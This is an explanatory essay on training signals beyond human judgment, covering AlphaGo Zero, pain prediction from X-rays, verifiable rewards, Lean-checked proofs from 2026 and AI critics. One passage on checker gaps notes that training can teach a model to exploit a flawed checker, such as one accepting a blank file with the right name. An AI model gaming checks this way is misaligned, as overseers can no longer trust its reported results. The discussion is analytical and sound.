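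### How an added signal removes a floor

If $S_H$ is the human signal and $S_A$ is an added one, the chain rule of information theory gives their combined information about the target:

$$I(Y^*; S_H, S_A) = I(Y^*; S_H) + I(Y^*; S_A \mid S_H)$$

The last term is the information the added signal provides beyond the human signal. For example, if random errors make 10% of the grades wrong, a grade carries only 0.53 of the 1 bit in the correct verdict. A second grader who copies the first adds nothing, even though the copied grade carries 0.53 bits on its own. A check that always gives the correct verdict adds the remaining 0.47 bits.

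Rodriguez Dominguez uses this rule to prove a proposition about when the floor disappears. An added signal with any new information about the target cannot raise the floor and usually lowers it. The floor is zero if the added signal is *sufficient*, which means that

$$I(Y^*; S_A \mid S_H) = H(Y^* \mid S_H)$$

The right-hand side is all the uncertainty about the target that remains once the human signal is known. The condition therefore requires the two signals together to determine the correct answer to every training example. A developer who has both signals can train on correct answers, so this part of the proposition is nearly true by definition.

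The proof of the claim about partly informative signals shows only that a lower bound on the error falls. It relies on the information-theoretic variant of the floor theorem, which ignores averaging. The error itself falls only if training uses the new information. In the HumanEval experiment, mixing in a perfect test result did not help.

An added signal also doesn't have to be sufficient. When two possible targets would produce the same human signals, the added signal only has to differ between them. Suppose graders guess whether programs work, and an automatic test never fails a working program but catches only 1% of broken ones. A single failure then decides between two opposite theories about which programs work. The chance of at least one failure is 99% after testing 460 broken programs, so more data can remove the error even though each test result reveals very little.

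### Go without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained two neural networks of the same design to play Go. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players in records from an online server. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Its training repeats three steps:

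- In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. The moves that the search explores most get the highest new probabilities, $\pi_a$.
- The program plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- Training adjusts the network to match the search and the result, by minimizing $(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$ and a small penalty on large parameters.

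The improved network then guides a better search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The network trained on human games predicted the human player's move in 60.4% of positions, a record at the time. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves, which were the other network's training signal, but better at winning, which was the target. It beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

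However, the experiment compares two complete training systems, which differed in more than the signal. A human record gives one move for each position, while AlphaGo Zero's search used 1,600 simulations per position to give a probability for every move. AlphaGo Zero could also generate as many games as it needed, and it had the exact rules for simulating them.

AlphaGo Master shows that starting from human data did not by itself limit a program to human-level play. Master used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used features designed by people. Further training on the results of its own games took it past its human examples, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but we can't attribute that margin to the human games alone, because the programs also differed in their features.

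### Asking patients instead of radiologists

In one medical case, the new signal came from a measured outcome. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades leave out something inside the knee.

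In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported, using about 25,000 X-ray observations from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, according to National Academies slides on the study. The network's prediction also explained more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the radiologists' grade did.

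So the X-rays contained relevant information that the grades left out. Training a larger model to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for finding that information.

But the study compared a network with radiologists, not with a second network trained on radiologists' grades, so part of the improvement could come from having a network read the images rather than from the training label. The network's score was also finer than the five-level grade, though it still explained more than the grade did when the researchers sorted it into five groups. Training still involved radiologists' judgments, because the researchers also tuned the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

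The choice of patients mattered too. Networks trained on a diverse group on average reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grades did. A network trained on the same number of X-rays, none of them from Black patients, reduced it only 2.3 times as much as the grades did.

A pain score is also a human report, so it isn't strictly an external signal. It helped because patients have information about their pain that radiologists lack. Such signals can be hard to get. According to the National Academies slides, hospitals routinely store X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but much more rarely with the patient's own account of pain.

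### Rewards from an automatic check

For language models, the main external signal is an automatic check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model in RLHF with a program. For a maths problem $x$ with a reference answer $a(x)$, the reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ equals } a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

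Training then works as follows:

- The model writes several solutions to each problem.
- A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference. For code, it runs the solution on a set of tests.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.
- The process repeats with the updated model.

One common algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, all eight fail more than 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this as a change in the statistical problem. Quality is hard to estimate from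 noisy human comparisons, while automatic checks give a cleaner reward but successes can be rare.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where training can use checks instead of human judgment. Many of these checks still depend on people, who wrote the reference answers and sometimes got them wrong.

### Proofs that no person had found

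A formal proof can be checked without a reference answer, so the check works just as well on a problem that nobody has solved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step. Ball notes that the system AlphaProof used the result of Lean's check as its training reward.

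AI progress on open problems was very fast in 2026:

- In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to prime numbers. In the process, it improved a long-standing bound on how many of those zeros satisfy the hypothesis.
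- In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study moving fluids, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called it a solution to one of the Millennium problems.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results, on which its models had worked for an average of three hours each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).
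- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Alpöge, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions exceeded 250,000 pages. No panel of human raters could have judged it in the ordinary way, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends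 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

These results rule out a general ceiling at human performance on tasks with a reliable check. They don't refute the human-bounded intelligence theorem, which assumes there are no external signals. They also don't show how much checkable rewards in training contributed. The models had learned from human mathematics, and Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. A checker can also help after training by rejecting failed attempts until one succeeds.

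Formalizing a known proof is weaker evidence on this point. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This was a great feat of formalization, but the model followed a 1995 account of a human proof.

### What a checker leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. The same post, as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.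 OpenAI had not said otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

With formal proof, people have to judge only one short statement instead of millions of lines. Most tasks don't have a statement that experts have vetted for years. Even in Go, Silver and colleagues had to choose a scoring rule, because the usual human rules don't give a definite score to a game that ends early. AlphaGo Zero trained with a version that does.

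More computing power doesn't make this choice unnecessary. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, considers a computer that searches for the correct labels of $n$ items by trying all $2^n$ combinations, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 items. A learner with good prior knowledge doesn't have to search blindly, so this number is a poor guide to real training. But Makrehchi argues that labels also express what a developer wants, which a faster computer can't supply.

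Tests for everyday tasks are often incomplete. *UI-Mate* (2026) trains models to operate computer programs through their graphical interfaces, and each task needs a checker to determine whether the model completed it. At a minimum, the checker must reject the starting state and accept a correctly finished one, but it can meet both conditions and still accept a wrong result. For example, if the task is to move a signed contract to an archive folder, a checker that only looks in the folder for a file with the right name would also accept a blank file with that name. *UI-Mate* therefore tests and repairs its checkers in a separate step.

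A gap in a checker is a shared error, and more training can teach a model to exploit it, just as it can with a flawed reward model. Training with a checker removes the error floor that came from human judgment, but gaps in the checker can create a new one.

Measured outcomes can also be the wrong target. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of an algorithm for allocating health care, which found that using health costs to measure prediction quality could disadvantage Black patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even a perfect prediction of cost, which is an objective number, would underestimate Black patients' needs. More data would not correct this error.

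Many tasks have no simple checker. Ball cites an analysis by Su and colleagues in which only 60.3% of maths problems and 45.4% of complex questions across many subjects had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could verify. Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" if the prompt determines the answer, but a research question may have a definite answer that nobody can confirm for decades.

### Whether the gains carry over

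The lack of an automatic checker for some tasks would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts at a time, with rewards from either an automatic check or a reward model based on preferences. The table shows percentages of correct answers on maths (MATH500) and code (HumanEval), and win rates on two chat benchmarks.

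| Training | Maths | Code | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths problems with checked answers raised the coding score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved chat, but much less than training with the reward model did. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, had similar chat scores (30.3 and 65.0), so using more checkable questions did not close the gap with reward-model training.

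More surprisingly, the reward model improved maths almost as much as the check did, without ever seeing a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some aspects of correctness. Most of the improvement in maths and code appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which would make sense if this training mainly drew out abilities the model already had. On the hardest competition problems, the model trained with the check scored 14.3%, against 11.7% for the one trained with the reward model. The experiment is too small to show whether training on preferences could take a model beyond what people can do.

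The chat scores should also be read with caution because they come from another language model's choices. A model trained on preferences has an advantage when a judge measures preferences. Adjusting Arena-Hard for length and formatting still left a gap of 77.0 to 62.8, so those features don't explain it. But the scores don't establish which model gives better advice.

The training method also affects how well improvements carry over beyond the training task. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on maths by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than models trained to imitate written solutions. The imitation-trained models often lost abilities they had before. Yin and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained a model to imitate 5,000 maths solutions. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%.

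Researchers cannot directly test whether training on tasks with checkable answers makes a model more correct on tasks whose answers cannot be checked. The closest substitute is to train in one area and test in another where correct answers are known but were not used in training. The result for code is encouraging evidence of this kind, but programming is much closer to maths than most advice or policy questions are.

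### When AI feedback adds information

Another option for tasks without a checker is to have a language model rate or critique the responses, often following principles that people wrote. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that signals from a model can reduce random error but don't add fundamentally new information about the target. This is right for a critic trained only on the grades it is meant to improve. But a critic can add information that the grades lack if its training data includes a textbook that corrects the graders' mistake, or if it runs the code.

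A critic can also help by doing more work. For example, a grader in a hurry may get a sum wrong, and a critic that redoes it can catch the mistake. In the strict sense of information theory, the critic adds no information, because the numbers in the sum already determine the answer. But information theory ignores the time reasoning takes, and graders and models have limited time.

How much a critic helps depends on whether it shares the graders' mistakes, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose graders mark 100,000 answers and get 10,000 wrong because of trick questions. A critic that is 90% accurate but makes the same mistakes would agree with every grade and find none of the errors. A critic with the same accuracy whose mistakes are unrelated to the graders' would disagree with about 18,000 grades, including about 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong ones. Experts could then find most of the wrong grades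 by checking fewer than a fifth of the answers. Real critics probably fall between the two, because language models share many mistakes with each other and some with the people they learned from.

AI feedback has worked well on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Ball describes DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained a model to check proofs against explicit criteria and list the errors it found. They added a second check to catch errors the first had invented. The system solved five of six problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition in which the top human score was 90. A proof is either valid or not, and finding a gap in one is often easier than writing one.

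Vaguer criteria give less consistent feedback. In Ball's tests, different models agreed on 67% of critiques based on principles in ordinary language and on 99.7% of verdicts from rules written as code, though models can agree and still be wrong.

### Whether a new signal counts as scaling

Part of the dispute over error floors depends on what people mean by scaling. If scaling has to keep the same kind of training signal, then AlphaGo Zero's switch from human moves to game results was not scaling, although playing more games afterwards was. On this definition, AlphaGo Zero supports the floor theorists' claim that developers sometimes have to change the signal.

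Others use "scaling" to mean everything a larger budget pays for, including automatic checks and millions of practice problems. Scaling in that sense has already taken models beyond human performance in Go and on some open problems in mathematics, which Rodriguez Dominguez's theory allows for. The two sides can therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether scaling removed the error.

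The boundary between human judgment and external signals is also less clear for language models than for Go. Web text includes weather records, experimental data and the output of computer programs. People chose to publish this material, but their judgment did not determine the numbers in it. A model that trains on more web text therefore gets some external signals even if its developers change nothing else. The assumption that all information about the target comes through human judgment may thus rarely hold in pretraining. That assumption is more plausible for a specific question that no measurement in the text bears on, such as which of two honest answers a particular user would find more helpful.
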